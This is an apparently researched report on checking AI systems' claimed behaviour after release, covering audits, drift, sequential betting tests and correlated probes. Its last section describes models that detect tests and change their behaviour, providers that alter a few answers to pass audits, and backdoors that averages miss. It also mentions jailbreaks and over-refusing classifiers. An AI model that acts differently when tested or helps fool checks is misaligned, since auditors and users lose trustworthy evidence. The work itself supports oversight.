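# Checking AI systems' claimed behaviour after release: continuous verification compared with one-time audits

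## Claims about AI behaviour and the two ways of checking them

Companies that develop and sell AI systems publish claims about how those systems behave. A developer may claim that its assistant refuses to help with cyberattacks, or that its speech recognition stays accurate in a noisy room. Customers and regulators rely on such claims, sometimes long after anyone last tested them. There are two broad ways to check a claim of this kind. In a static audit, an assessor tests the system once, usually before release, and others rely on the result afterwards. In continuous verification, a checker keeps testing the system that people are using, and decides by a stated rule when the claim no longer holds. Hosted systems run on computers that the provider controls, and customers reach them through an app or an API, the interface through which one program sends requests to another. The difference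 between the two methods matters most for these systems, because the provider can change them at any time without changing their names.

### The parts of a claim

A tester cannot check the claim "this assistant refuses 99% of requests of type X" without knowing what counts as refusing, which requests belong to type X, how to calculate the refusal rate, when to conclude that it falls short of 99%, and which system "this assistant" refers to.

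Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) contains a claim of nearly this form. Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt the model past its safeguards, so that it identified software vulnerabilities. In response, Anthropic trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and outputs, and reported that it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases.

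After blocking a request, the system notifies the user and passes the request to a less capable model, Opus 4.8, which may well answer it. A judge (the person or AI model that labels each response) who checks only whether Fable 5 answered would record a success, but one who checks whether the user got the information might not. The property therefore needs a definition before the counting starts. A refusal is a response in which the system declines to do what the user asked, whether the model or a filter declines. Over-refusal means refusing a request that the system should answer. The violation rate is the share of requests requiring refusal that the system answers instead, so a claim of 99% refusal is also a claim of a 1% violation rate. Accuracy under noise is the share of tasks a system gets right when its input contains disturbances such as typing errors or background sound.

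The dispute over COMPAS, an older tool that estimates for US courts how likely a defendant is to reoffend, shows what happens when people don't first agree on which property to check. As *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) recounts, the news organisation ProPublica found racial disparities in the tool's false positive rates. The tool's developer replied that the scores met another standard of fairness, calibration across groups. Both sides used the same data. Testing COMPAS every week would not have settled the dispute, because they disagreed about which standard of fairness to apply, not about the measurements.

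A model's refusal rate can depend heavily on which requests are used to test it. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub, a public page of test summaries, that its small model Claude Haiku 5.5 responded safely to all 300 harmful requests in a test about elections. The model refused 84.3% of harmful requests when it worked as a coding agent (61 requests, ten runs each), and 82.6% of 112 harmful tasks that involved operating a computer. The claim "Haiku 5.5 refuses harmful requests" could refer to any of these results. In the system card for GPT-5.6, which describes the model's safety tests, OpenAI warns that it built its main test set from cases its existing models handled badly, so the error rates do not represent average traffic. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI also estimated rates of disallowed content on a sample that resembles real traffic. The two kinds of rate are not interchangeable,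 because average traffic contains few determined attackers and a set of hard cases does not show what an ordinary user will encounter.

The threshold also depends on what is counted, since blocking 99% of requests is different from blocking 99% of attackers. If a safeguard lets 1% of attempts through, and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 15 times has about a 14% chance of getting through at least once. Some of Anthropic's tests account for repeated attempts. In one set of trials, attackers hid instructions in material that Haiku 5.5 read while working, and Anthropic reports a 7.1% chance of at least one success within 15 attempts. Small differences between results may also be due to chance. Haiku 5.5 refused one of 300 legitimate election requests (0.33%), while its predecessor refused none, and Anthropic treats that difference as within the margin of error.

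A model's behaviour can also depend on the instructions, settings and safeguards it runs with. Anthropic tested whether Claude Sonnet 5.5 acknowledges opposing views on political questions. It did so in 41.4% of cases through the API with no added instructions, and in 60.2% on the claude.ai website, where a system prompt (standing instructions from the provider) directs it to treat viewpoints evenly. In an August 2026 update on its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI states that it runs safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting in deployment, because that covers most use, and capability tests at the highest. Anthropic ran most of its agent tests on Haiku 5.5 without the extra safeguards in its products. That is a reasonable way to study a model, but it measured the refusal rate on a system that differs from the product.

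### What can change under one name

The full set of things that shape an output is the system's configuration. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, list the layers of a hosted system that a provider can change without changing the public name:

- the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training
- system prompts
- retrieval components, which fetch documents for the model to read, and other tools
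- misuse classifiers and safety filters
- inference parameters, such as how much randomness goes into the choice of each word
- the serving software, the hardware and the routing that decides where a request goes

Two people can also get different configurations under the same model name on the same day. Providers roll out updates in stages, run trials on a fraction of users, and apply different rules by region or account type. Another company that hosts the model may run a compressed version of it. These differences can arise without deceit, and Ristea and Mavroudis treat ordinary maintenance as their baseline case and deliberate concealment as an additional one.

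Some providers promise to keep part of the system fixed. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that the company does not update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID, the string a customer's program uses to call a model. For some earlier models, the company also accepts shorter aliases that point to the most recent snapshot. The documentation also states that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change over time. Both statements can be true only if "configuration" excludes the classifiers, and a claim about blocked requests may depend more on the classifiers than on the weights.

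Fable 5 went through two such changes in its first two months while keeping the same name. Anthropic withdrew the model on 12 June because of US export controls and restored it on 1 July with the new cybersecurity classifier, which flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before. In August Anthropic retrained the biology classifier. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), this cut biology-related fallbacks, the handovers to a less capable model, by about 85% in its own testing. An over-refusal rate measured in launch week would therefore have been too low for programmers in July and far too high for biology students in August.

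### Auditing, verifying and monitoring

*Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) defines an audit as "a rigorous and systematic evaluation of the core claims, expectations, or standards" that apply to an AI system, a definition it adopts from the Marquand House Collective, a group that wrote a book on the subject. Auditors can carry out an audit before or after deployment. After deployment, they can do it in response to an event, at intervals or continuously. At one end of this range, a static audit is a structured assessment that is done once and that people continue to rely on. At the other end, continuous verification is repeated active testing of the deployed system against a stated claim, with a rule for when the claim counts as broken. The checker tests the claim by sending probes, which are single test inputs.

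Monitoring is passive observation of real traffic, logs or complaints, without test inputs from a checker. Writers on auditing often use the word more loosely. Vadlamani and colleagues, for example, describe auditing as a statistical problem of monitoring whether a system violates its constraints, which includes active tests. The distinction between monitoring and active tests matters for refusals, because someone who only watches traffic sees only the requests that users happen to send. A month without a violation may mean that the safeguard works or that nobody made a request that would trigger it. Probes remove that ambiguity, but monitoring can reveal failures that users run into and no checker thought to look for.

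| | Static audit | Continuous verification | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Once, usually before release | Repeatedly, for as long as people rely on the claim | Alongside everyday use |
| Access | Anything from API queries to weights and training records | At least the ability to send probes to the deployed system | Traffic, logs or complaints |
| Choice of inputs | The auditor chooses them in advance | The checker chooses them and can vary them between rounds | Users choose them, without meaning to test anything |
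| What ends the result's validity | Any change in the configuration that affects the claim | A change after the latest round of probes | A change in the system or in what users ask of it |

The last row applies to continuous verification as much as to the rest. A round of probes on Monday is evidence about the system as it was that day. Repeating the probes only shortens the time a broken claim can go unnoticed. How much that helps depends on how often the system changes and how quickly a given number of probes can reveal the change.

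Continuous auditing comes from accounting, where auditors traditionally examined the books periodically, after the business had taken place. *Continuous Auditing of Artificial Intelligence* (Minkkinen, Laine and Mäntymäki, 2022) traces the continuous approach to Groomer and Murthy, who introduced it in 1989, and to Vasarhelyi and Halper, who added a monitoring layer for auditors in 1991. By 1999 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants had defined continuous auditing as a method for giving written assurance through a series of reports, each issued at the same time as the events it covers or shortly after. Minkkinen and colleagues apply the concept to AI, defining continuous auditing of AI as a nearly real-time electronic system that automatically assesses an AI system's consistency with relevant norms and standards. They scored existing AI auditing tools against six criteria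 from the accounting literature and found few that were directly suitable.

Continuous auditing doesn't transfer exactly from accounting to AI. An accounting auditor's software can check each transaction as it comes in, but a claim about how an AI system treats dangerous requests concerns events that may rarely occur in ordinary use, so the checker has to produce them. Some continuous schemes for AI stay closer to the accounting model. *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, contrasts conventional audits every six to twelve months with a process that keeps collecting evidence from a machine-learning system's development and operation, including datasets, model parameters, performance figures and indicators of robustness. Outside auditors can assess this evidence, and an authority then issues or revokes a certificate. Most of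 this evidence is available only if the developer cooperates.

What each party can check depends largely on its access. The provider sees weights, training data and logs, and can audit, verify and monitor. However, it lacks independence, and Diakopoulos suggests that "evaluation" or "assurance" may be a better word than audit when a product team examines its own product. A regulator may obtain documents, logs and sometimes deeper access. Outside researchers usually have only black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and read outputs. They can study a system before release only if the provider invites them or a law requires it. An organisation that builds a service on someone else's model, such as a hospital or bank, can send probes and hold the logs of its own service, but it does not decide when the model changes.

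In 2022, Minkkinen and colleagues thought continuous auditing was most relevant to internal audit departments because it requires continuous access to the system. Public APIs have loosened that restriction for hosted models. Anyone with an account and a budget can now send the same probes every week, although outsiders still don't know what they are probing.

### Bound and unbound claims

In conventional software, an auditor can solve this problem with a hash, a short string that a program computes from the contents of a file. Even a tiny change to the file produces a different hash. An auditor testing a device's firmware records the hash of the tested version, and an owner can later compute the hash of the firmware on their own device. A match shows that the auditor's findings apply to the owner's firmware, but not that the firmware is secure. Customers of a hosted AI system cannot make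 this check because they do not have the system's files.

Ristea and Mavroudis formally define the missing property. Let *i* be an identifier, such as a model name, and let *C* be the context in which people want to use a claim, such as all requests from any country over the next year. Let *r*(*i*; *c*) be the configuration, if any, that the identifier leads to on occasion *c* in *C*. The identifier has referential stability over *C* if *r*(*i*; *c*) is the same for every *c* in *C*. A security claim is bound if its identifier leads to a configuration and is stable over the intended context, and unbound otherwise.

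An identifier's stability therefore depends on context. Git, which many programmers use to track versions of their code, has three kinds of identifier that differ in stability. A branch name follows the newest version, so it is stable only briefly. A tag marks a fixed version by convention, though someone can move it. A commit hash always identifies the same version, because Git computes it from the content. An alias for a hosted model is like a branch name, while a dated model name is at best like a tag, because users have to trust the provider not to change the model it refers to.

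Every claim about a system has two parts. The first is that a particular configuration was tested and had the property, and the second is that the people relying on the claim are dealing with that configuration. Either part can be false while the other is true, and the two failures look alike from outside. Suppose a research group reports a 99% refusal rate, and a few months later a second group tests a model with the same name and gets 91%. The first group may have made a mistake, the second may have tested differently, or the provider may have changed the system. If the first group's claim isn't tied to a specific configuration, the second group cannot tell which. A regulator who certified the system has the same problem. Ristea and Mavroudis see two burdensome options for the regulator, which are to repeat the audit on a fixed schedule whether or not anything has changed, or to treat every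 interaction as one with a possibly uncertified system.

Under a strict reading of the definition, almost no claim about a hosted system is bound. Ristea and Mavroudis surveyed the configuration labels that OpenAI attaches to responses and found that none of the six model names they checked was stable, including the dated ones. But a new label does not necessarily mean new behaviour. They define instability in terms of "materially different" configurations, and which differences are material depends on the claim. New hardware may not affect refusals, but a retrained classifier probably will. An outsider cannot see which of the two has changed.

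Continuous verification repeatedly tests whatever system currently goes by the product's name, without establishing whether it is still the configuration that was audited. Each dated result describes the system as it was that day. That may be enough for a customer who wants to know whether the assistant still refuses certain requests, but not for a regulator who has to establish which version caused a harm. Tying a claim to a specific version would take something like attestation, a cryptographically signed statement of which software and model produced an output, which requires the provider's cooperation.

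### When evidence expires

A claim about an AI system can stop being accurate because the system changes, and some changes are easier to see than others. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) distinguishes two kinds. In version drift, the provider serves the same model under the same name but changes how it is served, for instance the infrastructure, filters or default settings. Facchini counts the July return of Fable 5, with unchanged weights and a new safety filter, as a documented case. In product drift, the provider replaces, redirects or withdraws the model behind the name. From 8 October 2026, for example, Google redirected requests for its model gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. Either kind can end what Facchini calls the temporal validity of an audit result, the period during which the result accurately describes what users get when they request the model by that name.

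Facchini builds on this with a theory of evidence anchoring, which classifies cases by where the audited property is found and who controls changes to the model. A property may belong to one model, like a flaw that no other model has, or to a whole class of models, like a bias they all pick up from similar training data. Changes may be controlled by the organisation responsible for the system or by a third party. An organisation that runs a model on its own machines decides when it changes, so an ordinary audit works well. The difficult case is a class-wide property in a model that a provider controls. Facchini predicts that when the provider changes the model, the property will persist but the evidence about the particular model will expire, and that neither the organisation nor the regulator will be able to tell from the evidence or the model's responses when this happens. The organisation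 remains responsible for the system, but its evidence may be about a model that is no longer in use.

The theory fits Facchini's own data. Over 13 months, language models from five providers kept favouring startup founders from elite universities, though the size of the preference changed. But the theory has been tested only lightly, because Facchini developed it after collecting the first two rounds of data and the study covers just one of the four combinations of property and control.

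Facchini suggests auditing a whole class of models, since a finding about the class survives a change of model. That works for a bias that every model shares, but it may not work as well for refusals. A particular refusal rate seems much more like a property of one configuration. Anthropic changed Fable 5's rate by retraining a filter, and Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of harmful coding requests, while its predecessor refused 66.6%. Some claims about safeguards do hold for a class. For example, Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks, the techniques for getting past safeguards, and a new version is unlikely to change that. But a buyer can't use that claim to work out how often a particular model's safeguards will hold.

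Facchini's other remedy is to return some control to the organisation accountable for the system, through notice periods, stable versions and a record in every response of which model produced it. Until providers offer these, Facchini advises organisations to use fixed versions where they exist, log which model answered each request, and keep the exact prompts and scoring rules of their tests. Facchini also advises them to start a new audit whenever the provider announces a retirement or redirect, or a configuration label changes. These triggers suit product drift, which providers usually date in a changelog or on a retirement page. Version drift seldom comes with a date, so an organisation that waits for an announcement will miss much of it. To notice it, the organisation has to keep sending probes even when nothing appears to have changed.

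## The statistics of testing once and testing repeatedly

A checker can test only some of the requests that users might send, and a language model may answer the same request differently the next time. The share of failures in a test is therefore an estimate of the system's failure rate, and part of any difference between two tests' results is due to chance. *evalci* (2026), a paper about a software library for comparing models, points out that one model's results on two runs of a test can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

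### What a clean test supports

Suppose a checker draws *n* requests at random from some population, and the system fails on none of them. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%, because any higher rate would make the result less likely. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a bound of almost exactly 3/*n* unless *n* is small. A bound of 1% therefore requires about 300 requests without a failure, and a bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000.

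Medical researchers use the same rule when nobody in a drug trial has a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers who combine such trials, warns that "zero events detected" does not show that the drug is harmless, and advises asking how thoroughly the trial looked for harm. Similarly, an AI system can get clean results because the judge overlooked violations. The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes, but the sample size is then the subgroup's own. If a checker spreads 300 probes evenly over ten languages, the bound for each language is about 10%.

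Claude Haiku 5.5 responded safely to all 300 harmful requests about elections. If those requests were a random sample of the harmful election requests that matter, this result would support a violation rate of at most 1% on such requests. It doesn't show how the model behaves on coding, where it refused a smaller share of harmful requests, or how the system will behave after its next update.

Requiring a test with no failures can also reject a system that meets its claim. If the claimed failure rate is at most 1% and the true rate is 0.5%, a test with 300 probes will still find at least one failure 78% of the time. A single failure in 300 probes raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6%. To bring it back to 1%, the checker needs about 470 probes in total, with no further failures.

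### Repeating an ordinary test

A fixed test can allow for a few failures. Suppose the claim is a failure rate of at most 1%, and the checker rejects it if 300 probes produce seven or more failures. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the checker will wrongly reject the claim in about 3% of tests, and if the true rate is 3%, the checker will correctly reject it in about 80%. This is reasonable for a single test but causes problems when the checker runs it every week.

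With a false-alarm rate of 5% per test, a checker that runs 52 independent weekly tests on an unchanged system has about a 93% chance (1 − 0.95⁵²) of at least one false alarm during the year, and should expect between two and three. Dividing the 5% among the 52 tests keeps the chance of any false alarm during the year to about 5%, but makes each test much less likely to detect a real change. The checker now needs eleven failures in 300 probes to raise an alarm, and a system with a 3% failure rate produces that many in only about three weeks out of ten.

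Adding new probes to the old ones and recalculating the result each time causes a similar problem. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) traces warnings about this to the 1940s and repeats the statistician Anscombe's name for it, "sampling to a foregone conclusion". Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) demonstrated it by simulation in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. They calculated an ordinary confidence bound with a 10% error rate on data whose true average they knew. When they calculated it once, at a sample size chosen in advance, the bound was wrong about as often as it should be. When they recalculated it as the data came in, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at some point soon passed 10%.

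Some tests designed for language models have this restriction. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, collect a fixed number of answers before and after a change, measure how similar they are in meaning, and shuffle the answers between the two groups to see how large a difference chance alone produces. This is a sound way to compare two versions once, but someone who ran it every week would have to correct for the repeated testing.

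### Testing by betting

A sequential test lets the checker look at the result after every probe without raising the false-alarm rate. One way to build such a test is to imagine someone who doubts the claim and bets against it. Let *p*₀ be the claimed maximum failure rate, and let *x* be 1 if the system fails on a probe and 0 if it passes. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1. In the version that Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, analyse, each probe multiplies that wealth by

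1 + λ(*x* − *p*₀)

where λ, a number between 0 and 1/*p*₀, sets the size of the bet. If the true failure rate is exactly *p*₀, *x* averages *p*₀ and the multiplier averages 1, so the game is fair. If the true rate is lower, the bettor loses money on average. Changing λ in the light of earlier results doesn't help, as long as the bettor sets it before seeing the next one.

The checker rejects the claim when the bettor's wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm. For α = 0.05, the threshold is 20. Ville's inequality (1939) guarantees that if the claim is true, the chance of ever reaching 1/α is at most α. To see why, suppose the bettor stops on reaching 20. If this happened more than one time in 20, the bettor's average final wealth would exceed the starting wealth of 1, which is impossible in a game with no expected profit. The 5% limit therefore applies to the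 whole test, however many times the checker looks.

Take a claimed failure rate of 1% and a true rate of 3%. A bettor who suspects a particular rate *p*₁ should set λ = (*p*₁ − *p*₀)/(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)), a formula that Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, use to set up their bets. Here λ is 0.02/0.0099, or about 2.02. Each failure then triples the bettor's wealth, and each pass multiplies it by 0.9798, a loss of about 2%. Because wealth multiplies, its logarithm adds up from probe to probe, and the average gain per probe is

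0.03 × ln 3 + 0.97 × ln 0.9798 ≈ 0.0132

The bettor's log wealth has to grow by ln 20, or about 3.0, which gives an estimate of about 230 probes. The true average is nearer 260, because the failure that ends the test usually raises the bettor's wealth well past 20. The checker rejects the claim at the third failure if that failure comes within the first 17 probes, at the fifth if within the first 127, and at the seventh if within the first 237.

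The bettor doesn't know the true rate in advance, and a badly chosen bet can lead to large losses. The table shows ln 20 divided by the average gain per probe for several true rates, with the claimed rate fixed at 1%.

| True failure rate | Probes needed, bet designed for 3% | Probes needed, bet designed for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | Usually never rejects | About 2,700 |
| 2% | About 1,500 | About 770 |
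| 3% | About 230 | About 230 |
| 5% | About 84 | About 73 |
| 10% | About 33 | About 21 |

With the bet designed for 3%, the bettor's wealth tends to shrink whenever the true rate is below about 1.8%, so the checker will probably never notice that a system fails 1.5% of the time. Ramdas and colleagues describe two remedies. The bettor can estimate the rate from the results so far and adjust the bet, or can split the starting money among several bets. If a third of the money goes on the right bet, that third has to grow 60-fold instead of 20-fold, which adds at most about 80 probes in the 3% case. Even with the ideal bet, however, showing that the rate exceeds 1% takes about twelve times as many probes when it is 1.5% as when it is 3%.

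The 3/*n* bound is a bet of the same kind. To challenge the claim that a system fails at a rate of *m* or more, a bettor can stake everything on the system passing each probe. Every pass multiplies the bettor's wealth by 1/(1 − *m*), so it reaches 20 after about 3/*m* passes, which matches the rule. But one failure leaves the bettor with nothing, and later passes can't recover the loss. Ramdas and colleagues call this strategy "betting the farm". A bettor who stakes less can survive an occasional failure but needs a longer run of passes to reach 20. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas bet against every possible failure rate at once and keep the rates against which the bettor's wealth has not yet reached 20. This gives a range of plausible rates that the checker can read at any time.

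### Detecting the moment of a change

A test of a fixed claim works well if the system was breaking the claim from the start. But a deployed system may meet its claim for months before an update changes its behaviour. Suppose the system in the example fails exactly 1% of the time for 1,000 probes and then 3% of the time. By the time the rate rises, the bettor's wealth has typically fallen to about 0.0001. Reaching 20 from there takes about 930 probes, four times as many as a fresh test would need.

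Methods for detecting a change avoid this by limiting how much old losses count. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) builds on two classical methods. CUSUM resets the bettor's wealth to 1 before the next bet whenever it has fallen below 1. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure adds one unit to the bettor's wealth before every probe, as if a new test started each time.

Giving the bettor free money makes the game unfair, so Ville's inequality no longer applies and a false alarm will eventually occur. The checker can still control the average run length, which is the average number of probes before a false alarm when nothing has changed. In the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, the bettor receives one unit per probe, so with fair bets the bettor's average wealth after *n* probes is at most *n*. If the alarm sounds when wealth reaches *A*, the average run length must therefore be at least *A*.

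After a change, the number of probes before an alarm is roughly ln *A* divided by the average gain per probe, the same form as the delay Saha and Ramdas derive. A checker who sends 100 probes a week and accepts one false alarm a year, or one per 5,200 probes, would need about 650 probes, or six and a half weeks, to detect a rise from 1% to 3%. Accepting only one false alarm in ten years adds just 175 probes, because the delay depends on the logarithm of *A*. Sending 1,000 probes a week, while still accepting one false alarm a year, cuts the delay to about six days but costs ten times as much. The size of the change matters most. At 100 probes a week, detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes about five months, even with the best bet.

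A regulator who will act on a single alarm may want a stricter guarantee that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Saha and Ramdas show how to get this guarantee, but the detection delay then grows with the logarithm of the time before the change, and there is always some chance of missing the change altogether. They also study a checker who knows neither the old behaviour nor the new. This checker cannot detect a change that came before the first probe, because the record looks just like that of a stable system. An outsider who starts testing after an unannounced update is in the same position and can compare the results only with the published claim.

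Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that methods of this kind should be a central tool for monitoring deployed language models, including their refusal behaviour. An alarm might lead the operator to start an audit, send cases to human reviewers or suspend a feature. Xie also warns that real conversations break the simple assumptions, because users react to earlier answers and the documents a system retrieves change over time. Sending each probe in a new conversation avoids part of this problem, but a checker who only monitors traffic faces all of it.

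### Two published tests and their assumptions

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) uses betting to test whether a model behaves differently from an earlier version. Both versions answer each prompt, and a scoring function rates the two answers from 0 to 1, for instance by how toxic they are. A small neural network, trained only on earlier results, sets the bets. If its outputs for the two scores are *a* and *b*, the bettor's wealth is multiplied by (1 + *a* − *b*)/e^ε. When the versions behave alike, *a* and *b* cancel out on average. Dividing by e^ε reduces the wealth at every prompt, so on average it grows only if the versions differ by more than the chosen tolerance ε.

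Richter and colleagues tested this on three small open models, training each one further to remove its safety behaviour and saving ten versions along the way. With at most 2,000 prompts per run and no tolerance, they detected even the Llama 3 versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time. Versions that had changed more took fewer prompts to detect. When they compared an original model with itself, false alarms stayed below 5%.

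The test needs the earlier version to still be available, which is often not the case for hosted models. A checker could save the old version's answers in advance, but the test would have to stop when those answers ran out. The test also needs a scoring function that captures the behaviour in question, and the guarantee covers only changes that affect the scores. An alarm does not necessarily mean that the model got worse. In one experiment, Richter and colleagues compared Llama 3 with a model that translates much better, and nearly always detected the difference within 100 samples. That is the right result for a test of whether two models behave the same, but a customer checking a claim about minimum quality would need a different test.

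Podkopaev and Ramdas designed their monitoring method to ignore harmless changes. They use a sample of data from before deployment to calculate an upper bound on a model's error rate. As new cases arrive, they update a lower bound on the current error rate, and this bound stays valid however often someone checks it. They raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a set tolerance. The same method works with a fixed limit, such as a claimed failure rate.

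In one experiment, a model that reads handwritten digits received several kinds of distorted image, with a tolerance of ten percentage points. Only shifted digits consistently set off the alarm, although to a person the shift looks like the mildest distortion. In another experiment, which added fog to photographs, only the heaviest fog did consistent harm. This selectivity is useful for checking a claim about robustness, because the input can change a great deal without making the claim false.

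The main assumption is that someone eventually learns the right answer for at least some of the cases. That is easy for digits, but refusals need a judge to label them, and judges make mistakes. The measure of error must also have a maximum, and the cases must be independent, although their distribution may drift. When it does drift, Podkopaev and Ramdas track the average error since deployment, and so does the later *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026). A long good record can then hide a recent decline. If a model was wrong 5% of the time over 1,000 cases and is now wrong 20% of the time, its average error won't pass 10% until 500 more cases have come in. Podkopaev and Ramdas explain that their method can detect changes if a new test starts at every step. It then guarantees a minimum average time before a false alarm (the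 average run length), instead of limiting the chance of ever raising one.

### When probes are not independent

The calculations so far treat every probe as independent evidence, but test sets often contain groups of related questions, such as paraphrases, translations or variants of one template. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) wrote 30 questions about whether a model accepts human oversight and phrased each one six ways, making 180 probes. Kaplan treats the question as the independent unit, because a model that answers one version badly is likely to answer the others badly too.

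The standard error, the usual measure of an estimate's uncertainty, is too small if it ignores groups of related questions, such as several about the same passage. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) corrects the squared standard error by adding the sum of (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*) over all ordered pairs of different questions from the same group, divided by *n*². Here *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ are the scores on the two questions, and *s̄* is the average score over all *n* questions. For an Anthropic model, the corrected standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on a reading test with several questions about each passage, 1.88 times on a mathematics test that repeats each question in several languages, and 1.10 times on another reading test.

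In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured the effect directly by drawing many tests from one collection of mathematics problems. When each test had 100 problems from 100 templates, the scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. When the 100 problems came from only ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. For these ten-template tests, ordinary 95% confidence intervals, which ignored the templates, contained the true score only 51% of the time.

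A standard formula from survey research shows how much evidence is lost when probes are correlated. If each group has *m* probes and the correlation between results within a group is ρ, the variance is 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times what it would be with independent probes. Suppose a system passes 300 probes that consist of 50 questions with six paraphrases each. With ρ = 0.74, the value Qiu estimated for the mathematics templates, they provide as much evidence as about 64 independent probes, and the upper bound on the failure rate is nearer 5% than 1%. For coding tasks from the same software project, Qiu found a typical ρ of only about 0.04, which would give a bound of about 1.2%. The checker can't estimate ρ from a test without failures, so they have to take it from other data, as Qiu recommends, or count questions instead of probes.

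In a sequential test, related probes can cause false alarms. Suppose a system meets its claimed 1% failure rate because it fails on every version of one question in a hundred and on nothing else. A checker sends it 30 random questions with six paraphrases each, using the bet from the earlier example. Each paraphrase of a bad question triples the bettor's wealth, so the six together multiply it by 729, which is enough to reach 20 even if the bad question comes last. A false alarm therefore occurs whenever the checker draws at least one bad question, which has a chance of about 26% instead of the intended 5%. Betting once per question, with *x* as the share of its paraphrases that fail, fixes this. Such a bet is valid because *x* can be any number from 0 to 1.

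The choice of judge and the wording of its instructions add uncertainty that running more probes doesn't remove. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that standard errors that ignored this uncertainty were 53% to 70% too small in tests of safety and political ideology.

Reusing the same questions can help a checker compare two versions of a system. If the same questions are hard for both versions, the difficulty largely cancels out of the difference between their scores. In Miller's worked example, where the two versions' scores have a correlation of 0.5, this reduces the variance of the difference by a third. But a checker learns nothing about other questions from a fixed set, so one who wants to estimate the failure rate as well as detect changes has reason to keep some questions and replace others.

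### Average requests and the worst request

Random probes estimate a system's average failure rate over some population of requests, but they reveal almost nothing about the worst request in that population. Suppose a certain phrase always bypasses a model's safeguards, but only one request in a million contains it. A checker who sends 300 random probes has a 0.03% chance of finding it, and it would take three million clean probes to support a failure rate of at most one in a million. An attacker who knows the phrase succeeds every time, so even a correct estimate of the average failure rate doesn't measure what the attacker can do.

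Repeating the test doesn't close this gap, because each round samples the same population. Richter and colleagues state that their test is not designed to catch very isolated changes such as backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave only on particular inputs. An update could add a backdoor without noticeably changing any average.

A deliberate search for failures supports different conclusions from a random sample of requests. If a tester finds one phrase that makes the model comply with a harmful request, that disproves a claim that the model never gives in, but not a claim that it refuses 99% of ordinary harmful requests. The checker can't count such failures in a betting test of the 99% claim, because the tester chose the requests for their power to cause failures. If the tester finds no failures, there is no equivalent of the 3/*n* bound for measuring how safe the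 system is. The bound would apply only to attacks drawn at random from a defined collection, and only to that collection, whereas a real attacker can invent a new attack, adjust it after each refusal and try again.

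## What happens when the provider or the model recognises a check

The previous section assumed that a system answers a probe as it would answer an ordinary user's question. That assumption fails if the provider spots the checker's questions and handles them differently, or if the model detects signs of a test and changes its behaviour. Sending more probes doesn't correct the resulting error, because every probe is affected in the same way.

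Most of the theory about providers that recognise a check comes from fairness audits of classifiers, systems that make yes-or-no decisions such as whether to grant a loan. In these audits the provider usually knows which questions come from the auditor, because regulators announce the audit or send questions through a special interface. Providers have used this knowledge, as Meta reportedly did when Japanese regulators searched for scam advertisements.

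### How few answers a provider has to change

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculate how much a provider has to cheat to pass a fairness test. The auditor asks about people from two groups and compares the shares who get a favourable answer. Let *d* be the difference between the two shares, ε the largest difference the auditor accepts, and *n*_min the number of people in the smaller group. Changing the answer for one person in a group of *g* people moves that group's share by 1/*g*, so a single change can reduce the difference by at most 1/*n*_min. A provider whose model would fail the test must therefore change at least

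⌈(|*d*| − ε) · *n*_min⌉

answers, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 400 questions split evenly between the groups, *n*_min is 200, so two changed answers can hide a gap of 0.01 above the accepted limit. If the smaller group has only 40 people, one is enough.

The same reasoning applies to refusals. In the fixed test described earlier, the checker sends 300 probes and rejects a claimed failure rate of 1% if the system fails at least seven. A system with a true rate of 3% would fail about nine, so its provider could pass the test by correcting three of those answers.

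An auditor can try to catch this with control questions, whose honest answers the auditor already knows, perhaps from asking them earlier through the public service. Suppose the provider changes *m* of the *n* answers, and *q* is the probability that it fails to recognise a control question as a control. Then *k* control questions expose the manipulation with probability

1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)^*k*

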